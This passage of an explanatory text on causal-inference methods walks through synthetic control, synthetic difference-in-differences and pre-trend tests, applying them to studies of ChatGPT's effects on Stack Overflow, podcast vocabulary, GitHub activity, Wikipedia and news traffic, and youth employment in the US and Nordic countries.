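del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also cite a study by Burtch and colleagues that used a synthetic control and found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks. The two studies agree on the total but not on who left. Burtch and colleagues found a sharp fall in posts by new users, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a fall of 8% among first-time posters and 22% among people who had posted between 11 and 100 times.

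The comparison forums soon stopped being useful as controls. By spring 2024, people in Russia and China could use models at least as good as the original ChatGPT, and models had become much better at mathematics. Stack Overflow was down to 30,000 posts a week by that May, but the researchers did not extend their comparison because they no longer had an unaffected forum.

### Building a synthetic control

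When researchers choose four forums by judgement, readers may suspect that a different four would have given a different answer. The synthetic control method instead uses past data to set the weight of each comparison series. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used it in 2010 to estimate the effect of California's tobacco control programme.

The analyst starts with a donor pool, which is a set of series that the AI system should not have affected. Each donor gets a weight. No weight may be negative, and together they must add up to one. The analyst picks the weights that make the weighted average of the donors follow the target series as closely as possible before the release, by minimising

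sum over periods before the release of (target − weighted average of donors)²

The weights then stay fixed. After the release, the weighted average is the counterfactual, and the gap between it and the target is the estimated effect.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 | 12 | 14 | 19 |
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Donor B | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
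| Synthetic control (⅔ A + ⅓ B) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

In this example, weights of two thirds and one third reproduce the target exactly in all three early periods. In period 1, ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 14 = 10. After the release the same weights give 16, so the estimated effect is 19 − 16 = 3.

Ordinary difference-in-differences would also give 3 here, because both donors rise by 2 in every period. The weights matter when donors grow at different rates. Suppose donor A went 8, 9, 10, 11 and donor B went 14, 18, 22, 26. Weights of two thirds and one third still give 10, 12, 14 and then 16, so the estimated effect is 3. But the donors' simple average grows by 2.5 each period, faster than the target did before the release. Difference-in-differences, using the average of the three early periods as the baseline, would therefore estimate an effect of 2.

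The restrictions on the weights keep the counterfactual within the range of the donors, so the analyst doesn't have to extrapolate beyond the observed data. They also mean that some targets have no synthetic control. If every donor lies between 8 and 26, no weighted average of them can match a target of 30. Even when a mixture matches the target closely, the match may be luck. With a hundred donors and only three early periods, some mixture will probably fit by chance, and there is no reason to expect that fit to continue in later periods.

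### Testing the gap with placebos

A gap of 3 means little until the analyst knows how far synthetic controls drift when nothing has happened. The usual check is a permutation test, with each donor in turn taking the target's place. Since the AI system should not have affected the donors, their gaps show the size of ordinary errors. Some donors are hard to match even before the release, so analysts divide the average squared gap after the release by the average squared gap before it, and rank these ratios. If r of the n donors have a ratio at least as large as the target's, then

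p = (r + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

With 19 donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05, which occurs when no donor's ratio is as large as the target's. The result therefore cannot fall below the conventional threshold, however large the effect. A twentieth donor lowers the minimum to 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048. This minimum depends on the number of donors, not on how many users or weeks each series covers. But adding a series that AI affected, or that never resembled the target, makes the comparison worse.

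### "Delve" in podcasts

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, especially "delve", far more often than people do. A rise in these words in written text may only show that people are pasting in ChatGPT's output, but in unscripted speech the speaker has to come up with the word. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for such words in podcasts, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They used a classifier with about 90% accuracy to select 824,634 conversational episodes that sounded spontaneous. They did not know which speakers used ChatGPT.

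The outcome was the share of each month's episodes that contained a given word. To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit human-written texts and compared word frequencies before and after. Words the models neither favoured nor avoided became possible donors. For "delve", they removed the 20 words closest in meaning from the donors, because people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less often, and a synthetic control containing "explore" would then fall and exaggerate the gap.

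From the remaining words, they took the 100 whose use had most closely tracked that of "delve" over the six years before the release. Only eleven received appreciable weight, led by "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). Donor words need a similar history of use to "delve", so they can be unrelated to it in meaning.

| Podcast category | "Delve" relative to its synthetic control, 13–18 months after release | p | November 2025 to April 2026 | p |
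|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | 0.010 | −15% | 0.25 |
| Education | +32% | 0.059 | −11% | 0.49 |
| Business | +31% | 0.040 | −30% | 0.069 |
| All topics | +9% | 0.22 | −35% | 0.050 |
| Sports | −7% | 0.66 | −38% | 0.21 |

The p-values for the earlier period test only for rises, while those for the later period test for changes in either direction. For science and technology, the p-value of 0.010 is the lowest that 100 donors allow, 1 ÷ 101. When Yakura and colleagues reran the analysis with only ten donors, the p-value was 0.091. This is again the lowest possible, 1 ÷ 11, so the higher figure does not by itself mean the evidence is weaker. Dropping the rules that excluded synonyms and ChatGPT's favourite words from the donor pool gave 0.050, and setting the weights by a simpler formula gave 0.040. Leaving out the ten podcasts that used "delve" most made almost no difference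 to the rise.

"Delve" was already notorious as a sign of AI writing, so the rise in that one word could reflect how it was chosen. A more convincing test covers 36 words, the top 1% of 3,535 ranked by how strongly ChatGPT prefers them. The researchers built a synthetic control for each word and measured how its growth changed after the release. Use of 28 words accelerated, 13 of them clearly, while 8 slowed, 2 of them clearly. On average, annual growth rose by 0.030 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 7% a year. When the researchers shuffled the preference scores among all the words, the average increase for the top 1% rarely exceeded 0.013. The 7% increase is far smaller than the 44% for "delve", which is evidently an extreme case.

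The timing of the change also fits the release. When the researchers moved the supposed release to each of 28 earlier months, the average change for the 36 words was close to zero. The p-value of 0.034 is again the lowest possible with this many dates.

Interest in AI also surged when ChatGPT was released. Words such as "gpu" and "python" became more common in science and technology podcasts because people were discussing new subjects. New subjects bring new guests, who may speak differently. But these guests could explain the results only if they favoured the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "boast" and "meticulous", which have nothing to do with AI. That is possible if more of them were academics, but it seems less likely than the researchers' explanation. ChatGPT may also have changed how often people use the donor words, in which case the gap measures how much more it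 increased the use of words like "boast" than the use of the donor words.

The later fall in "delve" is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that speakers began to avoid a word that sounded like AI, and newer models also use it less. But the synthetic controls use weights based on data up to 2022, so the predictions for April 2026 were for more than three years after that data ended. In sports podcasts, "delve" never rose and still ended up 38% below its synthetic control. That gap could be chance, or the synthetic controls could have drifted.

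The team also ran an experiment on whether talking to a chatbot can change speech directly. In a picture-guessing game with 496 people, a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. Participants later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. This makes the podcast result more believable, although the experiment tested people only a few minutes after the game.

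### Synthetic difference-in-differences

A synthetic control has to match both the level and the path of the target. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which Arkhangelsky and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires only that the two run parallel. Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, write it and its two parent methods as versions of one formula:

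effect = (target after − weighted target before) − weighted average over donors of (donor after − weighted donor before)

Ordinary difference-in-differences gives every donor and every earlier period equal weight. Synthetic control chooses weights for the donors and drops both "before" terms. The combined method keeps those terms and chooses weights for both donors and periods. It chooses donor weights that make the donors' average run parallel to the target, even if the two are at different levels. It gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the donors' outcomes after the release. It also penalises very uneven donor weights, so the estimate does not depend on one or two donors.

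In the example with donors at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 14, 18, 22, 26, adding 20 to the target throughout makes it 30, 32, 34 and then 39. No synthetic control can match those values, but synthetic difference-in-differences can still give the donors weights of two thirds and one third. The gap between the target and the weighted donors is then 20 in each of the three periods before the release and 23 after it, so the estimated effect is 3.

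### GitHub activity by country

Quispe and Grijalba applied all three methods to quarterly figures that GitHub publishes for each country. They compared 120 countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT at launch with 27 where it did not. The table gives their estimates per 100,000 people, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Baseline average | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
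|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 742 | +899 (147) | +595 (437) | +646 (146) |
| Projects | 1,098 | +1,657 (342) | +465 (621) | +205 (134) |
| Developer accounts | 527 | +579 (109) | +14 (204) | +52 (46) |

The difference-in-differences estimate is that access to ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developer accounts. The synthetic difference-in-differences estimate is about nine tenths smaller and could be due to chance. In an interview that GitHub published, Quispe said that the parallel trends assumption did not hold for these countries, and that eleven quarters of data before the launch were too few for a precise synthetic control. The remaining method, synthetic difference-in-differences, combines the other two and shows a clear effect only on code uploads.

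An increase of 646 uploads is 87% of the baseline average, which is too large to believe. Even if every developer in a country had gained as much as those in the field experiment with Copilot, total output would have risen by only 26%.

Measuring growth in number of uploads rather than in percentages may explain much of the excess. Suppose uploads grow by 20% both in a country that starts at 2,000 per 100,000 people and in one that starts at 100. The first gains 380 more per 100,000 than the second, and if only the first had ChatGPT, difference-in-differences would attribute all 380 to it. Synthetic difference-in-differences can correct this only if some weighted average of the comparison countries was already adding uploads as fast as the countries with ChatGPT, which is impossible if all of them were adding fewer. Repeating the analysis with the logarithm of uploads, as in the Stack Overflow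 study, would have been a useful check.

The comparison countries are also a poor match because war, sanctions or censorship can both keep ChatGPT out of a country and hold back its software industry. When Quispe presented the study, other researchers objected that developers in these countries could use VPNs, but that would make the estimate too small. The length of the period the estimates cover is also unclear. Quispe and Grijalba describe thirteen quarters of data, ending in early 2023, but 2,352 observations for 147 countries works out to sixteen quarters per country. The study is weak evidence about the size of ChatGPT's effect, and is useful mainly for showing how much the three methods can disagree on the same data.

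### AI summaries in search results

Since May 2024, Google has shown many American users AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. Publishers fear that people read the summary without visiting the websites it draws on, while Google says the summary's links send them visitors. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) tests these claims on Wikipedia, which publishes each article's monthly visits from search engines. The figures do not include the reader's country, so the researchers compared language editions instead. About 40% of traffic to the English edition comes from the United States, whereas readers of the German and French editions live mostly in Europe, where Google did not make AI Overviews standard until 2025.

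The researchers compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, and about 530,000 with the French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. Matching articles removes the effect of many news events, since interest in a film or an earthquake tends to rise in several languages at once. After the launch, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. The researchers estimated the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

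These are access effects, diluted by readers who never saw an AI Overview. If only Americans had access, a fall of 5.45% overall means a fall of 5.45 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 14% among American readers. The true figure is probably lower, because Google extended the feature to other countries from August 2024. Later audits found AI Overviews on about 18% of Google searches. If they also appeared on 18% of the searches that lead to Wikipedia, they would have had to eliminate about three quarters of the visits from those searches (14 ÷ 18). That seems high, so either the summaries appear more often on factual searches, which is plausible, or something else caused part of the fall.

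The evidence for parallel trends is mixed. A placebo test with an imaginary launch in March 2024 found no effect, but there are only five months of earlier data, and in some of them English traffic moved differently from German or French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculated how far the editions could drift apart each month after the launch before the result stopped being significant. The limit is 40% of the largest earlier monthly shift for German and 35% for French. They consider this robust, but if the editions drifted by half of that earlier shift each month, in the same direction for months, the data would be consistent with no effect. English traffic had been gaining on French before the launch, however, so the French comparison may understate the loss. If that trend had continued, the loss would be about 11%.

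The estimate depends on the comparison language more than the standard errors suggest. Compared with Japanese articles up to July 2024, English search traffic fell by 16.5%, three times as much as in the main comparisons. The researchers treat this as evidence only of the direction of the effect, because Japanese readers differ more from English ones and the period is shorter. Seasonal differences could also bias the estimate, since the months before the launch run from December to April and most of those after it fall in summer and autumn. If American students stop looking things up over a long summer break while German students are still at school, the method would attribute the difference to AI Overviews. A summer break cannot explain why English traffic mostly stayed low until December, but figures for the same months of 2023 would have shown whether the pattern was seasonal. AI Overviews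 probably reduced visits, and 5% is a reasonable estimate, though the true figure could be two or three times as large.

Not every site has been affected the way Wikipedia was. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) examines Reddit, a network of discussion forums. Google's rules keep sexually explicit forums out of AI Overviews, so the other forums can be compared with them even within one country. Activity in the other forums rose relative to activity in the explicit ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit benefits because AI Overviews often link to it, although it seldom ranks near the top of ordinary search results. The comparison rests on the easily doubted assumption that, without AI Overviews, activity in explicit forums would have followed the same trend as activity in forums about cooking or cars.

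There is no comparably good estimate for newspapers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that search visits to 30 newspaper websites were stable until May 2024 and then declined. But Google also changed how it ranks websites in August 2024, and traffic to the newspapers is not enough to determine whether AI Overviews or the ranking change was responsible. Zhao and Berman therefore ended their main analysis before AI Overviews arrived and studied what happened to newspapers that told AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit their sites.

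About three quarters of the newspapers blocked AI crawlers, at different times. Zhao and Berman used Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator for staggered starts and found that visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. Three separate sources of traffic data gave similar figures, but only one was significant at the 5% level. Synthetic difference-in-differences gave estimates of −9%, −7% and −2%, and all three intervals include zero. The smallest fall comes from a panel that records only human visitors. A 7% loss would also be surprising because chatbots sent newspapers few readers at the time, and a model trained before the block could still mention a newspaper after it.

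## Jobs: comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI

Labour economists score occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, but it can do far more of a copywriter's work than a cleaner's, so low-scoring occupations can serve as the comparison group, as the Russian and Chinese programming forums did for Stack Overflow. Most of the debate about AI and jobs relies on this method. Its results range from an employment shortfall of about a fifth among young Americans in exposed jobs to no clear effect in Finland.

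### Scoring occupations

An exposure measure is a score for how far AI could do, or is used for, the tasks of an occupation. Most employment studies use one that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. It starts from a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A task counts as exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. Human experts and OpenAI's model GPT-4 both rated the tasks, and employment studies usually take GPT-4's ratings. The score for an occupation is

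score = E1 + ½ × E2

where E1 is the share of tasks that a language model could speed up directly, and E2 is the additional share that it could speed up only with extra software built around it. If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 6 are directly exposed and 8 need extra software, its score is 0.30 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.50.

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) lists the scores of Norway's largest occupations. Building caretakers score 0 and office cleaners 0.03, while nurses score 0.34, office clerks 0.60 and one large group of software developers 0.77.

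The score reflects what language models could do in early 2023, and a high score can mean either that AI replaces workers or that it helps them. It also adds up tasks as if they were separate. Hernæs and Kostøl point out that a worker who no longer has to do some tasks may do the others better and become more valuable. Another kind of measure uses what people ask chatbots to do. Anthropic matches conversations with its chatbot Claude to the same list of tasks, and separates those in which the user hands over a whole task ("automation") from those in which the user and chatbot work together ("augmentation"). Scores of this kind shift as usage changes.

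### The regression

Researchers usually sort occupations into five groups by score and fit a regression of this form, often separately for each age group:

log(expected number of workers) = occupation level + month level + γ(group, month)

The occupation and month levels serve the same purpose as the country and week levels in the Change.org regression. The coefficient γ is the gap between an exposure group and the least exposed group, relative to that gap just before ChatGPT's release. Since the outcome is a logarithm, as in the Stack Overflow study, a γ of −0.10 means a fall of 9.5% relative to the least exposed group. Economists call the month-by-month path of γ an event study.

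With payroll records for each firm, researchers can also make the comparison within firms. They replace the occupation level with a level for each exposure group in each firm, and the month level with a level for each firm in each month. A firm that cuts all kinds of jobs by the same percentage then has no influence on γ.

In either version, γ measures an access effect, but only if employment in exposed and unexposed occupations would have followed parallel trends without AI. This is a strong assumption for occupations as different as programming and cleaning.

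### The American payroll data

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a payroll company. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. The revision covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, in firms with continuous records from January 2021 to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. If employment in the more exposed occupations had grown at the same rate, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of falling to 89%, so the shortfall is 19% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of this shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%.

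The headline figures in earlier versions of the study were relative declines of 13%, with data to July 2025, and 16%, with data to September 2025. Both came from the regression that makes comparisons within firms. The new headline figure of 19% is a simple ratio, calculated without a model. Comparing 13% with 19% exaggerates how much the gap has grown, because the shortfall measured by the ratio was already 15% in July 2025.

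The within-firm results have meanwhile become weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match jobs to exposure scores and filled in many of the occupation codes that were missing for about 30% of the sample. Under the first version's sample rules, the new data show a fall of about 5% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which is less than half the original estimate and could be due to chance. The fall in the next fifth is still about 12%. A within-firm comparison may miss part of AI's effect, because it ignores any cut in junior hiring that a company makes across all its occupations. Even so, the results depend so much on how the researchers clean the data that they deserve less confidence than the steady growth of the headline figure suggests.

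Older workers provide a partial placebo test. If demand for software or accounting had slumped for reasons unrelated to AI, 45-year-old programmers and accountants should have lost jobs too. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25. For every group over 35, it was at most about 3 points and not statistically significant.

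The test is only partial because a company that needs fewer people for any reason can stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, and people starting their careers depend most on hiring. The payroll records fit this pattern, since young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, but companies hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. In those groups, exposed and unexposed jobs are more similar in how much they depend on new hires, so a general hiring slowdown should affect both.

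The best evidence that AI in particular is responsible comes from the Claude data. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation score. The augmentation score made no clear difference at that age. There is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates would produce this pattern.

The size of the gap may be peculiar to ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey, with a 95% interval from a 5.5-point fall to a 1-point rise. The results are close for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one source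 and 21 in the other. They differ for education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs fell behind by 7 points in the payroll data but pulled ahead by 25 in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explains some of the difference, but without weights the overall gap in the survey is still only about 5 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their study "does not estimate a causal impact of AI". In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

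### Other American data

Official records show a similar decline. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries within states, rather than occupations, using US Census Bureau data that link employers to their employees. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, which would leave a decline of at least 9%.

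Hiring in the exposed industries dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out. Few employers could have handed junior staff's work to a chatbot by early 2023, so such an immediate drop suggests either that employers held back on hiring in anticipation or that something else was already reducing it. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends in these industries had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

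Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, studied workers of all ages using a monthly government survey from 2010 to August 2025. They compared occupations above and below the median on a measure of AI exposure based on Claude conversations. Unemployment in the two groups had moved differently long before ChatGPT, so they used synthetic difference-in-differences, which reduced the estimated rise in unemployment from 1.2 percentage points to 0.2. This result is consistent with the payroll study, because a problem confined to people in their early twenties would hardly show in the average for all ages.

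The same method gave a rise of $89 in weekly earnings, at 2010 prices. A change in the survey may explain part of that rise. Until April 2024, the published data listed anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly that amount. Since then, the data have listed each of the top 3% of earners as earning the average for that group. The new rule would raise recorded pay most in well-paid occupations, which tend to be more exposed to AI. Earnings in exposed occupations rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025. Average pay in an occupation also rises when employers hire fewer beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

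### The Nordic registers

The Nordic countries keep registers of almost every job, so researchers there don't have to rely on data from one payroll company's customers. Hernæs and Kostøl describe two studies that repeated the American design. In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% by the first half of 2025. They attribute part of the fall to the Swedish central bank's interest rate rises, which began in April 2022. In Finland, Kauhanen and Rouvinen's results were in line with earlier Finnish studies that had detected no effect.

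Hernæs and Kostøl used monthly records of all private-sector employees in Norway up to February 2026. Among workers aged 21 to 30, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 2% relative to the least exposed fifth, with an interval from −2% to +7%, a result they call an imprecise zero. Among all workers aged 21 to 60, the difference was 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of more than 2 points.

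The Norwegian result changes when the analysis follows the American study more closely, using full-time workers aged 22 to 25 in firms that existed throughout the period. On average since ChatGPT's release, the most exposed fifth has fallen only about 3% behind the comparison group. The two groups moved together until early 2025, but then a gap opened that reached about 30% by February 2026, larger than any in the American data.

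The 30% fall among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 is hard to reconcile with the result for ages 21 to 30. If a quarter of the exposed workers in the wider group are 22 to 25, a 30% fall among them would lower employment in the whole group by 7.5%, yet the gap for that group was close to zero at the end of the period. Either employment grew among people in their late twenties, in part-time jobs or in new firms, or the 30% is partly noise. A few more months of data should help show which.

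### Were exposed jobs already weakening?

The main objection to all these comparisons is that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT was released. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), first released in January and revised in October, makes this case using monthly unemployment insurance claims from each US state, which record the claimant's last occupation in one of 22 broad groups. Dividing each group's claims by its employment gives a rough probability that someone in that group is claiming benefits.

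The risk of unemployment is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones such as construction. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. After the release, the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off. If AI were putting these workers out of work, their risk should have kept rising as AI spread.

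The same occupations faced several other changes in 2022. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and their advertisements for software developers peaked early in the year. A change in tax law also made companies spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years. Frank and colleagues found a large additional change after ChatGPT's release, but it was no longer significant when they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate. AI is therefore not needed to explain the pattern, though it may still have played a part. Interest rates were rising while ChatGPT was spreading, so their effects are hard to separate in these data.

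Unemployment claims also miss many of the graduates at the centre of the debate, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim, and the payroll data suggest that the problem is a lack of hiring. Frank and colleagues therefore used more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a weak market for graduates rather than an effect specific to AI.

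Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only from 19 to 17 points. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also makes almost no difference. They acknowledge that this sensitivity measure may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work, because it is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening until June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

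Remote work is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring mostly disappears after adjusting for how many jobs in an occupation allow remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on payroll data, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work faded. The two teams used nearly identical methods, so the disagreement must come mainly from differences in their data.

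Education is the most serious problem for the payroll study. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap from 18 points to 9, which is borderline significant. In the sample of firms that begins in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer significant. If the pandemic damaged students' skills, or employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment removes a bias and the smaller gap is the better estimate. But AI may reduce demand for graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because exposure and education overlap so heavily. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates.

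### Why passing a pre-trend test proves little

Researchers usually defend parallel trends with a pre-trend test, which checks whether the gap between the groups was already changing before the release. In the regression above, the test is whether γ was close to zero in the earlier months. A failed test is a clear warning, and for the period before ChatGPT, Hernæs and Kostøl could reject parallel trends in every age group.

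Passing the test is much less informative. Suppose that exposed jobs lose 1 point a quarter relative to others for reasons unrelated to AI, and that the data include four quarters before the release. The gap changes by only 4 points before the release, so a test with a margin of error of 6 points will usually miss the drift. Over the next 14 quarters, the same drift produces a fall of 14 points, which looks like a large effect of AI.

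Reporting only results that pass the test can make the bias worse, as Chen and colleagues mention, citing work by Jonathan Roth. Suppose AI has no effect, and employment in exposed jobs, relative to others, is truly 102 a year before the release, 100 at the release and 98 a year later. Accurate measurements would show the earlier decline, so the analysis would fail the test. But if chance errors raise the measurement at the release to 102, the earlier decline disappears and the analysis passes. The same errors make the fall after the release appear to be 4 points instead of 2.

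In 2023, Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed an alternative to asking whether trends were parallel. Their method shows how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn a result. The analyst finds the largest shift in the gap between two neighbouring periods before the release, then assumes that in each later period the groups could have drifted apart by up to M times that amount without AI. Setting M to 0 assumes exactly parallel trends, while setting it to 1 allows the drift in each later period to be as large as the largest shift before the release.

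The possible drift accumulates each quarter. If the largest earlier shift was 2 points a quarter and M is 1, the groups could be 2 points apart after one quarter, 4 after two and 28 after fourteen, an average of 15 points over the whole period. Drift alone could therefore produce an estimated average effect of −10 points. Leaving aside sampling error, drift would be too small to explain the whole estimate only if M were below 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67. Statisticians call this limit the breakdown value. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's limits for Wikipedia traffic have the same interpretation.

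For Norwegians aged 21 to 30, Hernæs and Kostøl calculated the following ranges, converted here to percentages.

| M | Effect on employment in the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2% to +7% |
| 0.5 | −20% to +35% |
| 1 | −38% to +74% |
| 2 | −63% to +190% |

They correctly conclude that they found no negative effect that a violation of parallel trends could overturn. But their estimate of zero is precise only in the first row, and their own tests reject the assumption behind that row. With M at 1, the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall twice as large as the American one.

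The US comparison also depends heavily on the same assumption, as a rough calculation shows. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. That relative gain had disappeared by November 2022, and a further relative decline of 17 points followed by June 2026. The decline before ChatGPT's release averaged about 0.45 points a month over 29 months. If it had continued at that pace, relative employment would have fallen another 19 points over the next 43 months without any contribution from AI.

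The researchers argue that a correction after the pandemic boom should have stopped in late 2022, when exposed jobs were back at their earlier level. This is reasonable if the drop up to then was a correction. If it was the start of a longer decline in demand for young graduates, there was no reason to expect it to stop there. The case for an effect of AI in the payroll data depends largely on which explanation is right.

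### Comparing users with non-users in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers, instead of comparing them with workers in less exposed occupations, such as cleaners. They surveyed these workers with Statistics Denmark, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round in late 2024. They linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024. This goes beyond aggregate data because they knew who used chatbots, but they did not need to see anyone's conversations.

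They used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The results were similar for people who used chatbots every day or who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

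Comparing people within an occupation largely removes the main objection to the exposure studies. If higher interest rates reduce demand for programmers, they affect programmers both with and without chatbots. The method also measures actual use of AI instead of what AI could do in principle.

Denmark had a decline in early-career jobs much like the American one. Young workers' share of employment in these occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. The data rule out an additional fall of more than a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43% of workplaces encouraged them, so adoption at these workplaces can explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline.

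The comparison must still account for other differences between users and non-users. Danish users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users without such encouragement, but records show that this gap already existed before November 2022. Without those records, researchers could have attributed the whole gap to AI.

Spillovers are a bigger concern, because the method cannot detect anything that affects users and non-users equally. If employers stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to improve, employers without chatbots may do so as much as those with them. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that spillovers must be small, since they would affect non-users only if users' own earnings or employment had changed. They also report that 99.5% of non-users saw no effect on their pay. These are good arguments about competition between workers, but they don't address hiring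 freezes in anticipation of AI, which the researchers themselves list as a possible cause of the decline.

The workplaces also differed less in chatbot use than their labels suggest. Where employers took no initiative, 41% of workers had used chatbots for work, compared with 76% where employers only encouraged it. Dividing the 2% limit on total hours by this difference of 35 percentage points gives a limit of about 6% per user. If only daily use matters, the shares are 7% and 18%, and the limit is about 18% per daily user. The workplace results therefore estimate the effect of using AI less precisely than the effect of encouraging its use.

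An American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a different result. As Frank and colleagues describe it, junior employment fell starting in 2023 at firms that advertised for generative AI specialists, relative to firms that did not. Both results could be correct, because the firms that advertised are a small and unusual group, while the Danish survey covers ordinary workplaces where staff use an off-the-shelf chatbot.

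### Why the countries differ

| Country and study | Ages | Data to | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 22–25 | June 2026 | Occupations | −19% |
| United States, Tucker | 22–24 | Mid-2025 | Industries within states | −12% |
| Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues | 22–25 | June 2025 | Occupations within employers | −5.5% |
| Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl | 21–30 | February 2026 | Occupations | +2%, could be chance |
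| Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl | 22–25 | February 2026 | Occupations, continuing firms | −3% on average, −30% at the end |
| Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard | All | December 2024 | Users and non-users | Earnings and hours within 2% |

Differences in how much people use AI do not explain these results. Norway ranks third in the world in a Microsoft comparison of AI use, and Danish workers use chatbots about as much as Americans. Labour law and wage bargaining don't explain them either, because they are broadly similar across the Nordic countries, where the results differed. Strong employment protection might still push Norwegian employers to cut hiring rather than dismiss staff.

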